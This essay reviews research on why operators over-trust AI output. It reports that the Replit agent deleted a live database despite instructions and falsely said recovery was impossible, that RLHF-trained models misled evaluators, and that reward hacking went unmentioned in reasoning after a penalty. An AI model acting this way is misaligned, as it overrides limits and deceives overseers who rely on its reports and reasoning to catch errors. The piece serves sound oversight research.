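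Inconsistency is a fairly good sign of error as long as the answers that look odd are also the most likely to be wrong. But training, editing and summarising can make output look less odd without making it more accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are wrong, and that a visible anomaly appears in 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 outputs:

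| Output | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an anomaly | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| Without an anomaly | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The figure for clean output comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.045$$

An operator who has used this model for a few months may have learned that clean output is wrong about one time in 22. Then the developer makes a change that removes the anomalies but not the errors. Now all 1,000 outputs look clean, and 100 of them are wrong. An operator who still assumes the old error rate for clean output expects about 45 errors, less than half the real number.

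The operator also loses a way to choose which outputs to check. Before the change, checking the 105 outputs with anomalies would have found 60 errors. After it, checking 105 outputs at random would find 10 or 11.

Readers can also dismiss the same warning themselves. The tenant who found a way to reconcile the two notice periods was reading an output with an anomaly. Such outputs are wrong 57% of the time in this example, but a reader who explains the anomaly away will treat the output like one that is wrong 4.5% of the time.

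Cleaning is useful if it corrects the errors too. If the developer fixes all 60 wrong outputs that had anomalies, only 40 errors remain among the 1,000, slightly fewer than the operator expects. The number of errors stays within the operator's old expectation as long as the developer fixes at least 56 of the 60. But the operator can't tell by looking at the output whether the developer fixed 60 errors or none.

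These numbers are invented, and the real ones will vary with the model and the task. The example also assumes the operator doesn't know about the change. An operator who did know could stop treating clean text as a good sign.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models on people's judgments of the models' replies. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two replies and pick the better one. The developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model.

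Raters lower the score only for problems they notice, so in theory this training could remove the contradictions and leave the errors that raters miss.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. None of these evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

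Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the story model, one with a reward model built from general preferences between chatbot replies and the other with a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they simulated a hurried human in a simple way, by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
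|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more outputs after RLHF, although the models had barely become more accurate. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tried slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

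The outputs showed fewer obvious signs of error after RLHF, which may help explain why people accepted them. Before RLHF, the story model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Both versions invented evidence, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsense, while the later ones included convincing statistics. Wrong programs written before RLHF usually failed the first test an evaluator tried, while those written afterwards could pass every test the evaluator tried. In one case, the later program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier one, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

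This looks much like the worked example, with fewer anomalies and about as many errors. But a later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the training code cut them to roughly 480. The remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the argument was correct.

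The critics repeated the training for one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The critics also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs that were harder to read.

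The original paper's first author told critics that the reward model's view was limited on purpose because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The critics replied that those judges had other help and that the paper never mentioned the choice.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It weakens the finding about people less, because the critics did not repeat the human part of the experiment or dispute how the evaluators behaved. People accepted more of the wrong outputs when outputs were more consistent, whatever caused the consistency. Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct rather than to win approval, and those models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

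The two sets of results suggest that the danger depends on what the people or software giving the reward can check. When they can see the whole story, becoming more accurate is a good way to score higher, but otherwise sounding right may be the only way. A rater judging medical advice outside their own field may be closer to the second situation, though neither study tested this.

The critics accept that models in real products, trained on user feedback, have learned to mislead people. Training can also remove disagreement, which is another useful warning because it gives users a reason to reconsider. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. It also recounts how OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update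 in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

### Answers without hedges

A hedge is a word or phrase that softens a claim, such as "possibly" or "I'm not sure, but". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research on how language models use hedges. One study found that models used few of them because they prioritized being helpful and decisive. In another, models that had to state their confidence gave an average of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. A third found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which may be when users most need to know the odds.

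People respond strongly to this wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
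| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

About two thirds of people relied on an answer introduced with "I would answer it's", a phrase that expresses no particular certainty. Leaving out expressions of doubt may be enough for people to rely on a model's answer, even if the model doesn't sound certain.

In a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, participants agreed less often with a search system's answers to medical questions, and gave more accurate answers themselves, when the system used a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Designers who remove "I" from a chatbot's replies to avoid human-like language may make it seem slightly less like a person, but they could also weaken its warnings about uncertainty.

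Hedges help only if they appear on the wrong answers. In one condition of *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers knew which of the AI's contributions were wrong and hedged exactly those. Acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones hardly changed.

In another condition, they placed the hedges using the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, and 69% of the hedged contributions were wrong. People accepted 41% of these errors, down from 57% without hedges, but they also rejected many correct answers that had been hedged by mistake. They accepted 62% of the errors that the hedges had missed, up from 56%. The worked example would predict this rise, because an answer without a warning looks safer once some errors carry one. But none of the differences in this condition were statistically significant, so the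 rise may be due to chance.

More detailed signs of doubt can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but no better at spotting errors. Marking it on relations within the answer led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they took the marks to mean that someone had already checked the answer.

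### Hidden probabilities and longer explanations

A language model can assign a low probability to its own answer and still present it in a confident paragraph. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the difference between these probabilities and readers' confidence in the answers. In their illustrative example, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, while a person who reads the explanation puts the chance that the answer is correct at 0.95.

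The two main experiments involved 301 people in the United States and used answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each was correct. They could not see the model's probabilities.

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones by measuring how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would produce this result half the time. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, while the confidence of people reading the normal explanations was higher only 59% or 60% of the time. The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about likely errors, and most of it did not reach the reader.

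People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, but this result is harder to interpret. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice ones right. Someone who knew roughly how well the models usually performed could have seemed overconfident on this unusually difficult set. The comparison of right and wrong answers doesn't have this problem, because a general tendency to give high ratings would not affect it.

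The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confidence was highest with long explanations and lowest with none. People gave the right answer the higher rating 54% of the time with long explanations, compared with 57% when they saw only the answer and the phrase.

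The length effect matters for operators because a long explanation can look like evidence of careful work. References can have a similar effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they barely support the answer.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's probabilities, with "I am not sure" for low ones and "I am sure" for high ones. They used only the cases in their existing data where the wording happened to match, rather than showing people a matched set. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

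Even so, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Realising that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the person doesn't have a better one. An operator who can open the lease, run the program or ask a colleague is in a better position than these participants were.

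### Penalised reasoning

Developers use a model's reasoning text to watch for bad behaviour such as *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in training by a shortcut. For example, a model might write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. If the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut, a person or a monitoring program can catch it.

Penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning could remove the warning and leave the shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives evidence of this from a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, shortcut-related language appeared 61% less often. But among the shortcuts the model took, the share that its reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

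In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions over the same run. Someone who judged the run only by the model's reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had probably grown by about a quarter. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

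In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. However, this was a small run and not part of training any model Google released. Almost two thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning at the end, so reading it would have caught most of them.

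Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors and gives this kind of result as a reason, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Mowshowitz thinks developers have probably not yet trained against monitors hard enough to seriously damage monitoring, though he suspects that less direct pressure may be making it harder.

Google's experiment included no human readers, so any effect on trust is an inference. An operator who has learned that this model's reasoning usually mentions the shortcuts it takes will see reasoning that mentions none as a good sign, but it is a weaker sign after the penalty. A company can produce a similar result without training by hiding the reasoning from users or shortening it, although people can also misread unaltered reasoning.

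### Summaries that leave out failed steps

An agent may run for hours and then give its operator a three-sentence summary. Most of the steps it leaves out, such as opening the wrong folder, don't matter once the job is finished, but failed attempts can be evidence about the final result.

Imagine an agent that repairs programs and stops at the first repair that passes the tests. Half its jobs are easy, and each attempt has an 80% chance of being correct. The other half are hard, and each attempt has a 10% chance. A correct repair always passes the tests, and a wrong one slips through 20% of the time. The risk of a wrong repair then depends heavily on what happened before it:

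| What happened before the tests passed | Chance that the repair is wrong |
|---|---|
| No failed attempts | 20% |
| Two failed attempts | 57% |
| Unknown, because the summary leaves it out | 35% |

The failures matter because they show that the job is probably hard, and on hard jobs a repair that passes its tests is wrong more often than not. An operator who reads only that the program passes its tests can't tell whether the risk of a wrong repair is 20% or 57%.

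The effect depends on some jobs being harder than others. If every attempt on every job had the same chance of success, an operator could learn nothing about the third attempt from two failures. The effect also depends on some wrong repairs passing the tests, because those that fail never reach the operator. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some wrong programs passed every test that people had written under time pressure, so weak tests are a reasonable concern. But that experiment did not involve summaries. The idea that leaving out failed steps makes operators trust an agent too much is still an inference from how people treat other missing warnings.

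### When operators over-trust clean output

Among the conditions for over-trust, fluent and consistent text has the best experimental support. Longer explanations raised confidence without improving judgment, and contradictions in Theta's answers sharply reduced agreement. The experiments don't show how much fluency alone contributed, because the later outputs in Wen and colleagues' study differed from the earlier ones in several ways, including their logic and invented evidence.

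There is also some evidence that the effort of checking matters. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments in which the value of an explanation depended on how much effort it took to use. It also cites experiments in which making people think before accepting advice may have reduced over-reliance but required more effort. When Liao and Sundar offered people a one-click check, more than half skipped it. Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time for the same task, so their results can't show whether evaluators with an hour would have caught more errors.

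Costly checking makes the mistake in the worked example worse. Suppose that checking an output takes one minute and always finds any error, and that each error the operator misses costs 15 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile if

$$P(\text{wrong}) \times 15 > 1$$

An operator who thinks that 4.5% of clean outputs are wrong expects a one-minute check to save about 40 seconds on average, and sensibly stops checking. If that estimate is out of date and the real rate is 10%, each check would have saved an average of 90 seconds, which is more than the minute it takes.

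Rare errors plausibly encourage over-trust too, but this is an inference. The models in the main experiments were wrong far more often than a good model is on routine work. Theta and the chatbot that Yazan and colleagues tested were each wrong half the time, and Steyvers and colleagues' models were wrong on 37% to 50% of the selected questions. If a model's error rate is 2%, an operator who checks 20 outputs has a 67% chance of finding no errors, and may conclude that checking is a waste of time. Higher trust is partly justified here because the model is more reliable. It becomes over-trust if the operator treats the 2% as zero, or is just as confident in the model on a harder kind of task.

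These experiments also didn't compare people who found out about their mistakes with people who didn't, so they didn't test the effect of missing feedback. The argument that missing feedback matters is still fairly strong. The operator in the worked example could correct the old estimate by learning how many clean outputs had turned out to be wrong. In 100 outputs, they would expect 4 or 5 errors and find about 10, which might make them suspicious. In 10 outputs, they would have a 35% chance of finding no errors, and would probably carry on as before. Many operators get feedback on fewer than 10 outputs, because an error in a report or a program may be discovered months later, or only when someone else relies on it.

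## What people read into a model's written reasoning

When operators might not hear about an error for months, they can look for it sooner in the model's reasoning text, the steps it writes before its final answer. This text often contains "hmm", "wait a minute" and "aha", which people use when they hesitate or suddenly realise something, so readers can easily take it for a record of someone thinking. But the model produces those words the same way as all its other text, and developers commonly train it by rewarding correct final answers, regardless of the steps before them.

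Even a sentence or two of artificial "thinking" can give this impression. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit or a difficult feeling. Before the advice appeared, some saw a five-second panel stating the chatbot's aims, which GPT-4o had written to sound either caring or expert. The instructions for the advice were the same in every version. The caring statements raised ratings of warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and the expert ones raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. Neither significantly changed ratings of competence. The pause lasted five seconds whatever the problem, but one participant felt supported because the chatbot seemed to be "deliberating my circumstances".

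### A test of which sentence depends on which

Anyone who reads reasoning text as a thought process assumes that some steps led to others. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which ones did. They defined a causal dependence between two sentences by deletion. Take a sentence the model wrote, called the target, and delete one earlier sentence while keeping the rest. Then have the model write the target again. If its meaning changes, the target depended on the deleted sentence:

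$$\text{target depends on } c \iff \text{Next}(R) \not\approx \text{Next}(R \setminus c)$$

Here R is the question plus all the reasoning before the target, R∖c is the same text with sentence c deleted, and Next is the sentence the model writes after the given text. The crossed-out sign means the two sentences differ in meaning. At least one other sentence must come between c and the target, because otherwise the model would write the deleted sentence again.

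Levy and colleagues turned off random token selection, so only the deletion could change the result. A second language model scored the old and new sentences for similarity from 0 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out those in between.

Levy and colleagues created 50 questions from the reasoning of two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 school math problems that both models always solved. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, and the target depended on exactly one of the four. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees tried to pick that sentence, and the best scorers earned a bonus. As a hint, they saw how the target would begin if the correct sentence were missing.

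One question is about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the candidates are:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step"
- D: "First, let's understand the components here"

The correct answer is C, a phrase that many readers would skip as filler. Deleting it changed the target, the model's next step, to a sentence beginning "So first, maybe I should find". B looks like the obvious answer because it contains the number, but deleting it did not change the target, probably because the model could still get the number from the original question.

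On average, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. A scientific education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no clear difference.

Agreement between readers was also a weak sign that an answer was correct. At least half the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the questions, but that answer was correct on only 10 of them. Someone guessing at random would get about 6 of the 25 right, and would get 10 or more about 7% of the time, so even this small advantage may be luck.

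Participants got 38% right on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but only 21% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that people chose wrong sentences because they fit a plausible story, rather than just guessing.

### Easy sums and deleted sentences

The sums were so easy that the models may hardly have needed their reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by its effect on the final answer. They had a model continue 50 times from the text before a step and 50 times from the text that included it, then compared how often it reached the same answer:

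$$\text{importance} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{step included}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before step})$$

When small Qwen models worked on hard competition problems, their reasoning almost always contained at least one step that mattered. It was less likely to contain one when they worked on sums from the collection that Levy and colleagues used.

Deleting a sentence is also a crude way to test whether it caused what came next. A sentence can contain something essential and still be replaceable, like the 60 metres in candidate B. With randomness turned off, a deletion that barely shifts the probabilities can also make the model write a different reasonable sentence. The test measures whether a deletion changes the next sentence, and that change may not affect the answer. Someone who picked B could still have followed the arithmetic.

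A better measure might not make the reasoning much easier to interpret, though. In one geometry problem, Du and colleagues found two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first had no effect, while the second raised the chance that the model would reach its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models were poor at finding the important steps from the text alone. Training them for the task helped a lot with incorrect solutions but much less with correct ones. Because this test used models as judges, someone would have to repeat it with people.

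Levy and colleagues also used only two models from 2025, and could not test ChatGPT or Claude because their developers do not give outsiders access to the raw reasoning.

### Whether seeing the reasoning helps people catch errors

People can misjudge how the sentences are connected and still use them to spot a mistake. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge eight AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned money for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

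| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The results for people who saw the argument for the answer fit that conclusion more closely, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, and a difference of four points could easily be chance.

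Other data also suggest that the reasoning text persuaded people. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they said the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and 36% when they said it hadn't. They judged 56% of answers correctly in the first case and 67% in the second. Feeling that they had followed the reasoning was a poor guide to whether it was right, much as a sensible-sounding reply was for Garfinkel's students.

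People also notice a missing step in a model's reasoning less often than a contradiction or an invented detail. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an illustrated moral scenario with an AI's verdict and reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported one in 69% of cases where the researchers had added a contradiction, 66% where they had added an invented detail, and 39% where they had removed a step. They also reported errors in 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound. A confident tone cut the odds of reporting an error by about 40% but left trust unchanged. The question prompted participants to consider errors, so ordinary readers may notice fewer.

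Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six models. Readers have little reason to be suspicious of a gap in a summary, because summaries leave steps out on purpose. Most people see summaries because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them in place of the raw text. Some users do want to look more closely at the reasoning. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users reported reviewing it sometimes or often.

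Short, plain reasoning can help people a great deal in finding a model's errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5 solutions in six formats, with errors planted in some of the solutions. With ordinary step-by-step text, people located the error 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of sound solutions. With the most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, they located the error 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2% of sound solutions. These percentages come from few judgments, and the solutions had only about four steps, whereas raw reasoning can run for pages.

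*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 68 people in which flawed reasoning reduced acceptance of the AI's answer only from 94% to 86%. Accepting an answer that follows flawed reasoning is not always a mistake, because the answer can still be correct. In the paper's example, the AI first places Miami in California but then correctly answers that it is not on the West Coast. A closing sentence about certainty made a slightly larger difference, with 96% accepting the answer when that sentence was confident and 84% when it was hesitant.

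### Whether to call it thinking

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, want researchers to stop describing the tokens a model writes before its answer as thoughts. They accept that writing these tokens makes models more accurate, but they object to assuming that the words mean what they would mean from a person. For example, DeepSeek's researchers drew attention to an "aha moment" in R1's reasoning. A person says "aha" because something has just changed in their mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that when a model writes it, the next step differs only because the text is one token longer.

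Their best evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a search algorithm had explored it, and the correct path. For some models, the researchers replaced each record with one from a different maze. Those models found correct paths about as often as the others, or more often, even though the steps they wrote made no sense for the maze.

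This shows that intermediate text can improve a model's answers even when it doesn't describe a valid way to reach them. It does not show that this also happens in a large model trained on human writing. Kambhampati and colleagues allow that some passages may make sense to a reader, if only by accident. They also claim that people accept more wrong answers when they see reasoning text, but they rely on the study by Palod and colleagues, whose figures show no such increase.

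*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning text to notes on a whiteboard rather than a record of thought. The notes belong to a person who loses their memory every ten seconds and can read the board and add one word before each loss. The notes are essential, but they leave out whatever the person worked out in their head. The person might also use a private code, such as writing 52 for 42 and subtracting 10 when reading it back. An observer would then misread the board even if the final answer was right. The analogy shows how text could drive a calculation without explaining it, but it isn't evidence that models use such codes.

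On this view, changing a model's written reasoning should change its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting hints into the reasoning of three open models. The hints influenced the answers, but the models did not acknowledge this.

### Reasoning text as a warning sign

Researchers who monitor models can accept much of this criticism, because they need the reasoning only to reveal bad behaviour often enough to be worth reading, not to be a complete explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes the two properties in its title. Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, and *monitorable* if someone can use it to detect what the model is doing. If an agent's reasoning includes a plan to edit the tests, the operator should check the tests,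 regardless of how the written plan affected the agent's computation.

Monitoring may also work best on tasks that require written reasoning, where the test by Levy and colleagues has least to offer. Du and colleagues cite work by Scott Emmons and others indicating that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can solve a school sum without writing much down, but it would find it harder to carry out a long, difficult plan without leaving traces in the text.

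*Beyond Semantics* (2025), from Kambhampati's group, replies that it is unwise to rely on these tokens for monitoring in safety-critical work without better evidence that they correspond to the model's internal computations. Monitoring does not require that correspondence, since a warning that reliably accompanies the behaviour can be useful, whatever causes it. But the critics are right to ask for evidence, because a link found in one model may not hold in another and may weaken with further training, as it did under Google's accidental penalty.

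For an operator, a suspicious sentence in a model's reasoning is much more informative than a page of careful-looking reasoning. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 stories in which most readers thought the author had behaved badly, and asked for a verdict. Without a hint, 58% of the model's reasoning texts contained at least one step that clearly affected the answer. When the prompt included a hint that the author had done nothing wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of the texts contained such a step.

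## How people respond to a model's apologies and explanations after a failure

When an operator asks a model what caused an error, the model usually answers, often much as a colleague would, with an apology, an explanation and a promise to do better. In two widely reported failures, readers treated such answers as evidence of what had happened.

### The Grok apology

In January 2026, journalists reported that people had used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. Several outlets then reported that xAI was responding. Newsweek's headline said Grok had apologised, and CNBC's said Grok was fixing "lapses" in its safeguards.

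xAI had issued no such statement, as Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, explains. When Reuters asked for comment, it got the company's stock reply, "legacy media lies". But the reporters also saw a post by Grok on the social network X. The post expressed deep regret for an image from 28 December 2025, blamed "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters used it as a statement in its story and headline, which it later amended, and other outlets appear to have adapted the Reuters report.

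*No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images* reports that Grok posted its apology after a user asked for "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Another user asked for a "defiant non-apology" and got one signed "Unapologetically, Grok". Grok wrote both posts on request, so the first is no better evidence of remorse than the second is of contempt.

Reporters knew that Grok's account had posted an apology and that xAI had sent its stock reply. They added the idea that the company stood behind the apology, so readers of the headlines could infer that someone had investigated the failure and was fixing it.

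The reporters had reason to expect a company statement on that account. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Adolf Hitler, xAI used the same account for a real apology, according to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The company blamed a system update that had made Grok refer to extremist posts by X users, and said how long the update had been active. Wccftech quotes the company as saying it found the root cause "after careful investigation". The January post gave no cause more specific than "a failure in safeguards".

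### The Replit agent that "panicked"

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). When Lemkin pressed it, the agent wrote that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment" and "panicked" (Tom's Hardware). Lemkin said it had also invented reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025).

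| What the agent wrote | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|
| It had destroyed the data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable" |
| Nobody could recover the data | Replit recovered it |
| It had panicked | Nothing beyond the agent's own text |

Lemkin seems to have believed the second claim. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reverses changes to the database. Masad said that users could restore a whole project with one click, and a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* confirms that Replit recovered the data. Even so, the AI-generated summary in an OECD incident monitor entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), recorded "permanent data loss".

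A person's confession is persuasive because people seldom incriminate themselves without cause. A model has no job or reputation to lose, so its confession is weaker evidence. In this case the agent correctly reported the deletion but wrongly said the data couldn't be recovered. An operator who believed both statements might have given up on data that was still available.

Lemkin and the press also attributed motives to the agent. Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin had nicknamed the agent "Replie" and called its behaviour "rogue" and "deceptive". Several outlets wrote of a "cover-up", which implies that the agent invented data to avoid being caught.

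Agents can invent data for simpler reasons. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. They did this mainly when nothing in their input showed that the tool had failed. When the input showed the failure, they reported it honestly. Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell whether something similar happened to him.

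We also can't infer much about the agent's sincerity from its apology, because Lemkin asked for one. According to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, Lemkin had the agent write a grovelling letter to Replit's support staff. Replit responded to the incident by automatically separating development databases from live ones, which protects users regardless of why the agent deleted the data.

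### Where a model's explanation comes from

A model asked why it failed continues the text, as it would after any other prompt. It doesn't examine records or test possible causes, as a company investigating a failure would, unless it has tools to do so and uses them. A question that assumes guilt therefore makes a confession likely. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, ChatGPT apologised for its advice about hiring a giraffe, although the conversation was new and it had given no such advice.

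Parts of a model's account can still be useful. An agent can restate commands and error messages that remain in its conversation, and the operator can check them against the log. It can also offer general knowledge, for example that language models sometimes invent references. But it would need some access to its own earlier internal states to report accurately that it panicked.

People sometimes assume that models can access information that they can't. Ball describes a lawsuit in which publishers accused Google of training Gemini on copyrighted books. Their complaint quoted Gemini as confirming that it had been trained on the novel *The Fifth Season*. A person usually knows whether they have read a book, but a model cannot consult its training data. Long, exact quotations from the novel in Gemini's output would be better evidence than its answer.

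Models can also write convincing reasons for decisions they didn't make. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), three older models explained 20 demonstrably wrong actions by another agent. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of them and Gemini justified 19, for example by presenting a mistake as a cautious way to save money. Twenty cases are too few to rank the models.

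### How far models can report on their own states

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces its self-explanations by the same process as its other output, with no access to that process. Recent experiments suggest this claim may be too strong.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if the model registered the fact about its own state before putting it into words. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer may just be repeating its training. To test for introspection, researchers can alter a model's internal activity directly and ask about it. The visible text stays the same, so the model cannot find the answer by reading. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that such alterations changed the model's reports.

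*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of introspection test and found other explanations for the models' success. In one, models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with those states but could not reliably distinguish it from changes to the input. They may have noticed something odd without knowing it was internal.

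The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and notes that people are also unreliable at explaining their own choices. In experiments from the 1970s, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

A self-explanation can also be useful without fully describing what happened inside the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their answers helped other models predict how the explaining models would answer in other cases. The explanations helped on average, but about 7% of those from leading models and about 15% of those from two small models led every predictor to the wrong answer.

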